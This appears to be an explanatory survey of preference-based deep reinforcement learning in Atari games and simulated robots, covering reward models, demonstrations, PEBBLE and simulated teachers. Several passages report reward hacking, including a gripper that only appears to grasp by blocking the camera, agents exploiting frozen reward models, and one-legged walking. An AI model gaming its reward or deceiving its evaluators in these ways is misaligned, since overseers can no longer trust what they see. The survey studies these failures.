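# Preference-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning in Games and Robotics After 2017

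## How does an agent learn from human comparisons?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act by asking someone which of two samples of its behaviour is better. It grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment (the screen of a video game, say, or the joint angles of a robot) and takes an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A reward function gives each step a number, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of those numbers. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, defines the goal this way. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with many layers. A programmer usually writes the reward function, but in preference-based reinforcement learning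 a second neural network learns it from a person's choices.

### Why a programmed reward is hard to write

Some tasks come with a reward, such as the score in an Atari game, but most do not. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward for these tasks would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from clear what that function should be. A designer can give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, but an agent that starts by acting at random may never succeed, and then it has nothing to learn from. So designers add smaller rewards for progress, but the agent may find a way to collect those without doing the task.

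Experts often get reward functions wrong even in toy problems. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to write a reward function for an agent that had to keep itself fed on a small grid and could eat only when it was not thirsty. Of these experts, 53% wrote one whose best policy was not the behaviour they intended.

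Published benchmarks have the same problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) covers systems in which language models write and revise reward code. Part of it concerns simulated humanoid robots that are supposed to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the human raters found all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies earned about as much, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a high reward through behaviour the reward's designer did not want.

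Preference-based methods use people's ability to judge behavior by watching it. Anyone can see, for example, that a robot rocking in place is not walking. An agent could instead learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person performing the task, but few people could demonstrate a gait for a body with many joints and a nonhuman shape. A person also cannot score every step the agent takes, because deep reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

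### The loop

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had a person judge only a tiny sample of the agent's behaviour and trained a network to predict their judgments of the rest.

Training begins with a policy network that has random weights. The program records the agent's behaviour, cuts segments of one to two seconds from the recordings, and shows them in pairs, as video clips, to a teacher. In most of the paper's experiments with people, the teacher is a contractor given a short written description of the task. The teacher chooses one of four answers: the left clip is better, the right clip is better, they tie, or "can't tell". A question and its answer together form a comparison, which papers also call a query, label or piece of feedback. The program discards the "can't tell" answers and stores the others.

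The stored comparisons train the reward model, a network that estimates a numerical reward for each moment from what the agent observed and did. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on these predicted rewards. As the policy changes, the agent's new behaviour gives the teacher new segments to compare, and the reward model learns from the new answers. These processes run in parallel, so the agent keeps training while the teacher decides.

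Collecting comparisons throughout training matters, because when the researchers collected them all at the start, agents sometimes learned bizarre behaviour. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explained why in *Learning through human feedback*. Once people stop giving comparisons, the agent still reaches situations that no one has judged. The reward model has to extrapolate there, and where it overestimates the reward, the policy learns to seek out those situations.

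The team asked people to compare clips rather than score them because their comparisons were more consistent. Very short clips saved no time, since the teacher first had to work out what was happening, so the team chose the shortest length beyond which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. For query selection, which means choosing the pairs to show the teacher, they trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

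### From choices to rewards

The teacher says only which clip is better, and the reward model has to produce a number for every moment. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the two. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the predicted reward at moment $t$, given observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the first and second segments. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first is

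$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Only the difference between the sums matters. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the teacher's actual answers as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all stored comparisons:

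$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \ln \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \ln \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right]$$

Here $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the teacher chose the first segment, $\mu_1 = 0$ and $\mu_2 = 1$ if the teacher chose the second, and $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$ for a tie.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first segment and 1 for the second. The model gives the first a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 7.39/10.11, which is 73%. If the teacher agrees, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the teacher picks the second segment, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.81. Agreement pushes the two sums further apart, in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model had given to the other answer. Disagreement pushes them together, in proportion to 0.73, and past each other if it keeps recurring. The teacher never marks the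 good moment within a segment, so the network can identify it only because similar moments appear in many segments, some preferred and some not.

Adding the same constant to every predicted reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the segments are equally long. The comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward scale, so Christiano and colleagues normalised the predicted rewards before training the policy on them. They also assumed that one answer in ten is random. This assumption changes the 73% to 71% and keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so a mistaken click on an obvious pair cannot produce a very large loss.

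### What the agents learned in 2017

The paper's main experiments used eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a four-legged "Ant" run, and seven Atari games. These benchmark tasks already had a programmed reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to grade it. They also removed indirect clues to this true reward by blacking out the score on the Atari screen and no longer ending an episode when a robot fell over.

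On each robot task, people answered 700 comparisons. The same method was also tested with a scripted teacher, a program that always picked the segment with the higher true reward. With 700 human comparisons, agents nearly matched those trained directly on the true reward, and with 1,400 scripted comparisons they slightly outperformed them. Human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as scripted ones, depending on the task. On Ant, however, human teachers did clearly better than the script, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

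Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents often did about as well as they did with 40% fewer comparisons from a scripted teacher. In Q\*bert, the agent with human teachers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score, because overtaking is hard to discover by chance and the human teachers rewarded any progress towards it. The evidence for these differences between human and scripted teachers is thin, since each human result comes from a single run, while the scripted results average three or five.

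The experiments with no programmed reward are closer to the method's purpose. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned from 900 comparisons to do backflips and land upright each time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Writing a backflip reward by hand took the researchers two hours and produced a less elegant flip. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the results only by whether they looked right. Such judgments can be wrong. In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared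 to grasp it.

### What it cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings would soon bring diminishing returns. Their estimate assumes a task that anyone can judge after a few minutes' play. Leike and colleagues, a group that included three of the same researchers, wrote that hundreds or thousands of comparisons per task were still too many for real-world problems. Most later work has agreed and has tried to reduce three sources of waste.

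An untrained agent gives the teacher little worth judging. In the 2017 experiments, a quarter of the robot comparisons and 500 of the Atari comparisons used clips from a policy with random weights. When both clips show a robot twitching on the floor, the teacher's choice provides almost no information about running. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) began from demonstrations for this reason in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They added that random exploration may never reach the interesting parts of a game, in which case the teacher can't give feedback on them.

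Even a well-chosen question with two possible answers yields at most one bit of information, or somewhat more if ties are common. It yields less when the answer is predictable. In the example above, where the model is already 73% sure, the expected yield is 0.84 bits. Ibarz and colleagues put the rate at a few hundred bits per hour per person. By contrast, a demonstration of the same length contains a whole sequence of actions.

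The amount of experience an agent needs also depends on the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from experience gathered by the current policy. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Soft Actor-Critic* that such algorithms need new samples for each update of the network, and the Atari agents of 2017 trained for 50 million steps. Off-policy algorithms also reuse old experience, which they keep in a replay buffer. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this buffer as a fixed-size queue in which new steps push out the oldest, and the algorithm trains on steps drawn from it at random.

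Reusing past experience can make training unstable because the reward model keeps changing. Each step in the replay buffer carries the reward that the model predicted when the step was stored, so the algorithm trains on a mixture of outdated rewards. On-policy methods avoid this problem by discarding past experience, but they learn more slowly. They also need more answers from the teacher, because the reward model needs new ones for as long as the agent's behaviour keeps changing. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) identified these problems and introduced an off-policy method in response.

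### Scripted teachers and feedback efficiency

Researchers have to run a new method many times, on several tasks and with several budgets, to find out whether it saves comparisons. Contractors in 2017 needed three to five seconds per comparison, so ten runs of 1,400 comparisons on one task would take a person between 12 and 19 hours. A scripted teacher answers immediately. It also makes grading exact, because its answers come from a known reward function that researchers can measure the agent against, while a person's reward function is unknown. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave both reasons in *B-Pref* for building their benchmark on simulated teachers.

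Such experiments measure feedback efficiency, which is how well an agent performs for a given number of comparisons. On locomotion tasks, B-Pref divides the agent's total true (programmed) reward by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two agents performed equally well.

A scripted teacher is convenient, but it requires a programmed reward, which the method was meant to do without. It also usually answers without error, fatigue or hesitation. *SPEAR* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, says that many systems and benchmarks still assume this idealised teacher, and calls it unrealistic. Some experiments do use people, but most are small, and the teachers tend to be the researchers. In *LEMUR* (2026), for instance, the researchers each answered 200 comparisons in under half an hour as a proof of concept. They knew the task and the method, unlike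 the contractors of 2017.

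## What do demonstrations add in Atari games?

Ibarz and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate recordings of an expert playing each game, so that the teacher would have behavior worth comparing from the start. They then asked the teacher for comparisons, which let the agent perform better than it did through imitation alone.

### Imitation first, then comparisons

The agent learns by deep Q-learning (DQN). Its network estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays well afterwards. The agent nearly always picks the action with the highest value. Training moves each value towards the reward for that step plus the slightly discounted highest value in the next situation.

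This rule fails if the agent has only demonstrations to learn from. They cover a narrow part of the game, and nothing in them corrects the network's values for actions the expert never took. Some of those values will be too high by accident. Because the rule always uses the highest value, it spreads the error to earlier situations. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) dealt with this in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, whose method is known as DQfD, by adding a "large-margin" loss:

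$$J_E = \max_a\left[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the expert's action. The margin $\ell$ is 0 for that action and a positive number for every other action. Ibarz and colleagues set that number to 1. Suppose the expert's action has a value of 2 and the best alternative has a value of 1.6. The largest term in the brackets is then 2.6, and the loss is 0.6. The loss falls to zero once the value of every alternative is at least 1 below that of the expert's action. An agent that picks the action with the highest value then chooses the expert's action.

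The agents of Hester and colleagues still received the game's score. Ibarz and colleagues replaced it with a reward model of the 2017 kind, and training runs in this order:

1. The agent trains on the demonstrations. The reward model still outputs small random numbers, so the agent learns mainly from the margin loss.
2. The agent plays, and the teacher compares 500 pairs of clips from its play, each clip 1.7 seconds long.
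3. In some runs the program adds automatic labels. It pairs each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as better. This gives 1,000 more comparisons and takes none of the teacher's time.
4. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.
5. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, now with meaningful rewards.
6. The joint loop begins. The agent plays 100,000 steps, the teacher compares random pairs of clips from them, and the reward model trains on the enlarged set. The loop runs 500 times, and the teacher gets fewer questions as it goes on.

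The replay buffer holds the agent's latest million steps and keeps the demonstrations permanently, but it stores no rewards. Whenever the algorithm samples old steps, the current reward model computes their rewards, so the agent does not learn from outdated ones. Three years later, PEBBLE used relabelling for the same purpose in robot control.

### The experiments and their cost in human time

Six of the nine games also appear in the 2017 experiments. The team added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they require so much exploration that agents rarely do well without demonstrations. Each agent trained for 50 million steps without access to the score.

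The researchers compared four set-ups: imitation alone, comparisons alone, both together, and both with automatic labels. The teacher gave 1,133, 1,700, 3,400 or 6,800 answers. Most experiments used a scripted teacher, with three runs per condition. In separate runs, contractors with no reinforcement learning experience gave 3,400 or 6,800 answers to agents that also had demonstrations.

A person making 750 comparisons an hour needs about nine hours to make 6,800. The Montezuma's Revenge demonstrations contain 17,949 steps at 15 steps a second, or about 20 minutes of play. Demonstrations for the other games last between 12 and 84 minutes, with the longest for Q\*bert. Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, helped significantly, and half worked about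 as well as all of them. These times don't account for the skill of the player, who was an expert game tester. Someone who can judge a game but not play it well could not have supplied these demonstrations.

### Results by game

The table shows average scores. The agents in the three comparison columns learned from a scripted teacher, which answered 6,800 comparisons in the 2018 study and 5,500 in the 2017 study. The 2018 agents with demonstrations also had automatic labels. Ibarz and colleagues list scores in only six games for agents trained on comparisons alone.

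| Game | Expert | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true score | Comparisons alone, 2018 | Comparisons alone, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 | – | – |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 | – | – |
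| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 | 19 | 20 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 | – | – |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Demonstrations helped most in Q\*bert and the three exploration-heavy games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. With comparisons alone, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and extra comparisons did not help in Hero. In Q\*bert, agents trained with demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons outperformed agents trained with 6,800 comparisons alone. But these gains are over very weak agents. Even with demonstrations, the agent reached less than a tenth of the expert's score in Montezuma's Revenge.

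In Enduro the demonstrations hurt performance, because the expert drove worse than the agents and the margin loss kept training them to imitate the expert. Phasing out that loss during training raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Breakout the automatic labels lowered the score. Good players send the ball through a gap so that it bounces behind the wall of bricks. The expert never did this, so the labels favoured weaker play.

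Ibarz and colleagues report superhuman play in Pong and Enduro, meaning that the agents beat their expert. This was not hard in Pong, where the expert lost by eight points on average. Agents trained without demonstrations also beat the expert in both games, so the superhuman results are due to the comparisons.

The combination beat imitation alone in seven of nine games according to the paper's abstract, and in eight, all but Private Eye, according to the results section. The discussion also gives seven, for runs with about 1,000 comparisons, and the abstract may refer to those runs. In Private Eye, comparisons made the agent much worse than imitation alone unless the team added automatic labels.

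Agents trained on the true score did better than agents with a reward model in seven of the nine games, most of all in Seaquest. The player in Seaquest steers a submarine that has to surface for air, which agents with a reward model never learned to do. The researchers had hidden the end of each game from them and substituted a small penalty, which an agent could make up for by staying down and shooting more enemies. Comparisons also convey the size of a reward poorly, because a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. Ibarz and colleagues add that their 6,800 comparisons covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience, whereas the true score covers every step.

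Among agents that use the same learning algorithm, demonstrations clearly help in four of the nine games. Comparing these results with those of 2017 does not isolate the effect of demonstrations, because the team also changed the algorithm. The 2017 Atari agents used A3C, an on-policy method, while these use DQN. With preference comparisons alone, DQN did far better than A3C in Enduro and far worse in Beamrider and Q\*bert. In Q\*bert, adding demonstrations brought DQN roughly to the score that A3C had reached without them.

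### Why human answers did worse

Ibarz and colleagues found that agents trained on the contractors' answers did better than agents trained on scripted answers only in Beamrider. The two did about equally well in most games, but the agents trained on the contractors' answers were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

The contractors made mistakes in 5 to 10% of comparisons. To measure the effect, the researchers had the script give wrong answers at similar rates. Scores fell little in most games but dropped significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards in that game are so rare that most pairs of clips contain none, which makes the few informative answers important.

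The contractors also tried to steer the agent, although they had been told to judge only the outcome visible in the clips. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from letting the ball past and getting an easy hit after the restart. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, which trapped agents in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

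Similar guidance helped the Ant robot and the Enduro driver in 2017, so it is not always a mistake. The evidence is also limited, since the contractors' reward models came from single runs. Part of the gap may come from delay, because the contractors' answers arrived about every six hours, or 1.2 million steps of play, while the script answered every 100,000 steps.

### Other ways to save comparisons

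Several attempts to learn more from each of the teacher's answers failed. The 2017 rule for query selection, which selects pairs that several reward models disagree on, did no better than random choice and slowed reward model training, so the team chose pairs at random. Semi-supervised learning, which draws on the many frames that no teacher has judged, saved few comparisons and made training less stable, although a later method used it successfully. Asking the teacher to compare two clips from the demonstrations made no difference.

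The agents were also very sensitive to small differences between the recordings and their own play. The team once accidentally blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the two, and the agents' scores fell to zero in the games that depend most on demonstrations.

Starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons has since become the standard approach, according to Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the separate stages complicate training. Brown, Ek and Mullins's method, LEOPARD, instead uses both kinds of feedback throughout training. It extends the principle of the automatic labels by always ranking every good demonstration above anything the agent does. On four simulated tasks, with 16 runs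 per condition, it clearly beat a pipeline that used demonstrations first and comparisons second. Its demonstrations came from agents that had already trained on the true reward, so the learner had little chance to overtake them. When a learner does overtake its demonstrations, ranking them above its own behavior can cause problems, as Enduro and Breakout show.

### Can a new agent learn from a finished reward model?

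Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their best scripted run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that had trained alongside a changing model, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed. The agent had found behaviour that the model overrated, which is a form of reward hacking. Agents could exploit the model's poor timing, since its predictions matched the true score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000.

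While the teacher was still giving feedback, the team saw reward hacking only temporarily. They inferred that continuing feedback prevents it in Atari games. Once an exploit becomes common in the agent's play, it appears in the clips and the teacher ranks those clips lower.

The inference is plausible, but the experiment changed two things at once. Nobody corrected the frozen model, and the new agent started from scratch, so it may have encountered situations that the earlier clips did not cover. Training a new agent with the finished model while a teacher kept answering would have separated the two explanations, but the paper reports no such run.

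Later retraining tests suggest that the range of behaviour shown in the comparisons matters a great deal. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) worked with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained agents with 2,000 scripted comparisons, froze each reward model, and trained five new agents on it. They also varied how much the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons. When it practised for 8 million steps in total instead of 1 million, it ran better, but the new agents ran worse. The researchers suggest this is probably because clips of a skilled runner nearly all show good running, so the reward model learns little about how to get from bad running to good, which a beginner needs. A high score for the original agent is therefore poor evidence that its reward model is sound.

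The same researchers found a partial remedy in a small grid world with two rooms. A single reward model sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards in the room the original agent seldom entered, and new agents went there. Averaging five models reduced these errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. In an even simpler grid, extra training did not harm the new agents, so the HalfCheetah result may not hold everywhere.

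Some frozen reward models work well. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) trained a reward model on a ranking of 12 poor demonstrations per game and collected no further feedback. In the best of three runs, agents trained with this model beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, but they scored nothing in Hero. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a similar test with reward models that were not learned from comparisons. Agents with a frozen model matched the oracle baseline in five of seven tasks, and reward hacking occurred where the model had failed to capture the true reward.

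There is also evidence that feedback on an agent's exploits can correct them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that trains a policy on a flawed human-written reward, collects comparisons between its behaviour and that of a safe reference policy, corrects the reward, and repeats. In tests with simulated preferences on benchmarks designed to provoke reward hacking, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

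But continuing feedback is not always enough. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested three simulated robot-arm tasks. Reward models trained on 52,326 scripted comparisons predicted more than 92% of unseen answers correctly. Yet a robot trained to feed a patient succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% when it was trained with the true reward. In the training data the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the model had learned to reward moving it forward, even past the patient's head. In a preliminary follow-up, the researchers added comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour over 50 rounds, much as Ibarz and colleagues had done, but performance remained poor. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found a similar limit in simulations with language models. Repeated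 rounds of feedback reduced overoptimisation but never eliminated it, and the gains levelled off after three rounds.

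## How does PEBBLE save comparisons, and what happens when the teacher errs?

Lee and colleagues designed PEBBLE to show the teacher behavior worth judging without relying on recordings of an expert. The agent explores on its own before the teacher answers any questions. It then learns from all its past experience, and the program keeps the rewards in that experience up to date.

### Exploration before the first question

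For its first 10,000 steps the agent has no teacher and earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. A state here is a list of numbers, such as the positions and speeds of the robot's joints. The reward for state $s_t$ is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state in the replay buffer. Suppose that a state is a single number, that $k$ is 2, and that the buffer holds 0, 1, 2 and 3. A visit to 1.5 earns ln 0.5 = −0.69, because the second-nearest stored state is 0.5 away. A visit to 8 earns ln 6 = 1.79. Once the buffer also holds 7.5, 8 and 8.5, another visit to 8 earns only −0.69, so the agent does better to look elsewhere.

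The sum of these rewards is a proxy for the entropy of the visited states, $-\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)]$, which is high when the agent spreads its visits widely. The probability $p(s)$ of each state is unknown, but stored states lie far apart where it is low, so the distances between them can be used to estimate it.

Exploration teaches the agent to move in varied and coherent ways, but not to do the task. Some of the benefit can disappear when the agent starts learning from the teacher's answers. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which builds on PEBBLE, reported that performance dropped at this point, especially when some of the answers were wrong. PEBBLE keeps the policy from exploration but resets the network that estimates future rewards, and the new estimates can quickly make the policy worse.

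### Old experience with current rewards

PEBBLE trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm with two kinds of network. The critic estimates values $Q(s,a)$, as DQN does. The actor is the policy, which learns to choose actions that the critic values highly while keeping some randomness. For each step that SAC draws from the replay buffer, it adjusts the critic to reduce

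$$\left(Q(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma \bar V(s_{t+1})\right)^2$$

Here $\bar V(s_{t+1})$ is the estimated value of the next state, and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.99. The stored reward $r_t$ can be out of date. Suppose an early reward model gave 0.5 to every step in which a robot leaned forward, and later comparisons lowered this to 0.1. The old steps still have a reward of 0.5, and the critic keeps learning from them. Because values add up future rewards, an excess of 0.4 per step can inflate the value of leaning forward by as much as 0.4/(1 − 0.99) = 40. The policy then favours leaning forward despite the teacher's later comparisons.

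Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE relabels the whole buffer by running every stored step through the new model and overwriting the old reward. This takes some computing but none of the teacher's time. It also lets PEBBLE reuse steps from the exploration phase as training data for the task, with their novelty rewards replaced.

Lee and colleagues claim to be the first to show that unsupervised pretraining and off-policy learning can make preference-based training much more efficient. The claim is too broad for off-policy learning, which Ibarz and colleagues had already used in Atari games. Their way of recomputing old rewards has the same effect as relabelling. PEBBLE added the exploration phase and evidence that the approach works with SAC in robot control.

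### What PEBBLE achieved

The main experiments used a scripted teacher and ten runs per condition. Three tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks: Walker (two legs), Cheetah (running) and Quadruped (four legs). With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in all three. The baseline, the 2017 method rebuilt with a newer on-policy algorithm called PPO, received up to 2,100 comparisons and still fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. However, the baseline had no exploration phase, and adding one improved its results on Walker and Quadruped.

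PEBBLE also matched SAC and beat the baseline on all six simulated robot-arm tasks tested from Meta-World, but these tasks needed far more feedback. PEBBLE received 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons for closing a drawer, opening a window or door, and pressing a button, and 25,000 to 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. Contractors in 2017 needed three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, a person would need 42 to 69 hours to make 50,000 comparisons.

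Lee and colleagues tested which parts of PEBBLE mattered by removing them in turn on Quadruped. Relabelling greatly improved performance, and exploration further sped up learning and raised the final score. Comparing longer segments worked better than comparing single steps, probably because they give more context.

The human experiments were much smaller, and the trainers were the researchers. They watched one-second clips and spent at most an hour on each behaviour. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, down from 900 in 2017, and Quadruped learned to wave a front leg from 200. The trainers could also choose which leg it waved. These behaviours had no programmed reward, so the evidence that they were learned is that they look right on video.

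In the Walker task, an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward earned the maximum score by walking on one leg, an example of reward hacking. After 200 human comparisons, the agent walked on both legs. A scripted teacher could not have corrected this fault, because it would have based its answers on the same reward, which the one-legged walk already maximized.

### Six simulated teachers

The scripted teacher in PEBBLE's experiments never made a mistake. Lee and colleagues built six scripted teachers for B-Pref, five of which each differ from this ideal teacher in one way.

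| Teacher | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the segment with the higher total true reward | No errors |
| Stochastic | Picks at random, with odds that favour the better segment | Bradley-Terry formula applied to the true rewards |
| Mistaken | Answers like the oracle, then sometimes reverses the answer | 10% of answers |
| Skipping | Discards the question if both segments earn too little | Below 10% of the agent's current average for a segment |
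| Indifferent | Declares a tie if the totals are close | Gap below the same threshold |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of the segment | Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the next |

The thresholds rise as the agent improves. If the agent earns a reward of 500 in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 25 per 50-step segment, and the indifferent teacher calls two segments a tie when their rewards differ by less than 2.5. For the short-sighted teacher, the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the weight.

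The stochastic and mistaken teachers tend to err on different pairs. If the true rewards add up to 11 for one segment and 10 for the other, a gap of 1, the stochastic teacher picks the worse segment with probability $1/(1+e)$, or 27%, and the mistaken teacher does so 10% of the time. At a gap of 5, the stochastic teacher errs only 0.7% of the time, while the mistaken teacher's rate is still 10%. Their error rates are equal at a gap of about 2.2. The stochastic teacher's errors therefore fall mostly on close pairs, where choosing the wrong segment matters less.

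B-Pref covers two locomotion tasks from the Control Suite (Walker and Quadruped) and two robot-arm tasks from Meta-World (pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole). It scores the arm tasks by success rate and the locomotion tasks by normalised return, where 1 means as good as training on the true reward.

### What B-Pref found

Lee and colleagues also compared PEBBLE with the PPO version of the 2017 method when both began with exploration and chose their questions in the same way. PEBBLE still did better in most cases, with the largest lead on the arm tasks. This is stronger evidence for off-policy learning than the original comparison, in which the methods differed in several ways.

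Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the oracle, skipping and indifferent teachers, but often did badly with the mistaken and stochastic ones. On Quadruped, the skipping and indifferent teachers produced better agents than the oracle. One likely reason is that the oracle must pick a winner however small the gap, and the reward model then treats a trivial difference like a large one.

The 2017 method allowed for error by assuming that one answer in ten is random. Lee and colleagues tried a similar correction, called label smoothing, on Walker with 500 comparisons from the mistaken teacher, but it improved results only marginally.

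B-Pref also tested query selection. On Quadruped, the best rules chose pairs the reward model was uncertain about, either because several models disagreed or because one model put the probability that the teacher would prefer a given clip near 50%. Choosing pairs to cover as many different situations as possible was slower than random choice and no better. The uncertain pairs drew more ties from the indifferent teacher, so the agent received fewer clear answers, yet it scored higher. The benefit depends on the task. In the PEBBLE experiments, the same rules gave no extra gain on Walker and Cheetah and made little difference on the easier arm tasks.

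The timing of questions mattered less. Lee and colleagues compared a constant number of questions per session with a schedule that began with twice as many and another that began with half as many. Neither alternative improved performance much in most tasks, although the 2017 and 2018 experiments had both used more questions early on.

B-Pref's designers acknowledge its limits. The tasks have dense rewards, so nearly every step earns something, and the agent reads joint positions instead of images. Each teacher has only one kind of fault, whereas a person may be short-sighted, careless and undecided in the same session. The benchmark also does not test whether a learned reward still works when the environment changes.

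### How much do wrong answers cost?

Cheng and colleagues ran PEBBLE with most of these teachers and with a mistaken teacher that erred more often. The table shows average returns for Walker and Quadruped, where the maximum is 1,000, and success rates for two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and hammering a screw into a wall.

| Task | Oracle | Indifferent | Skipping | Short-sighted | 10% wrong | 30% wrong |
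|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 749 | 431 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | – | 125 |
| Button Press | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 93% | 22% |
| Hammer | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% | – | 9% |

Ties and skipped questions did no harm, and short-sightedness mattered only on Walker. Wrong answers were far more damaging. When 30% of answers were wrong, PEBBLE lost about half its score on Walker and four-fifths on Quadruped, even though Cheng and colleagues had doubled the number of comparisons to compensate. On Hammer they had quadrupled it, from 20,000 to 80,000. Smaller differences in the table are less reliable because results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points for Hammer with the oracle.

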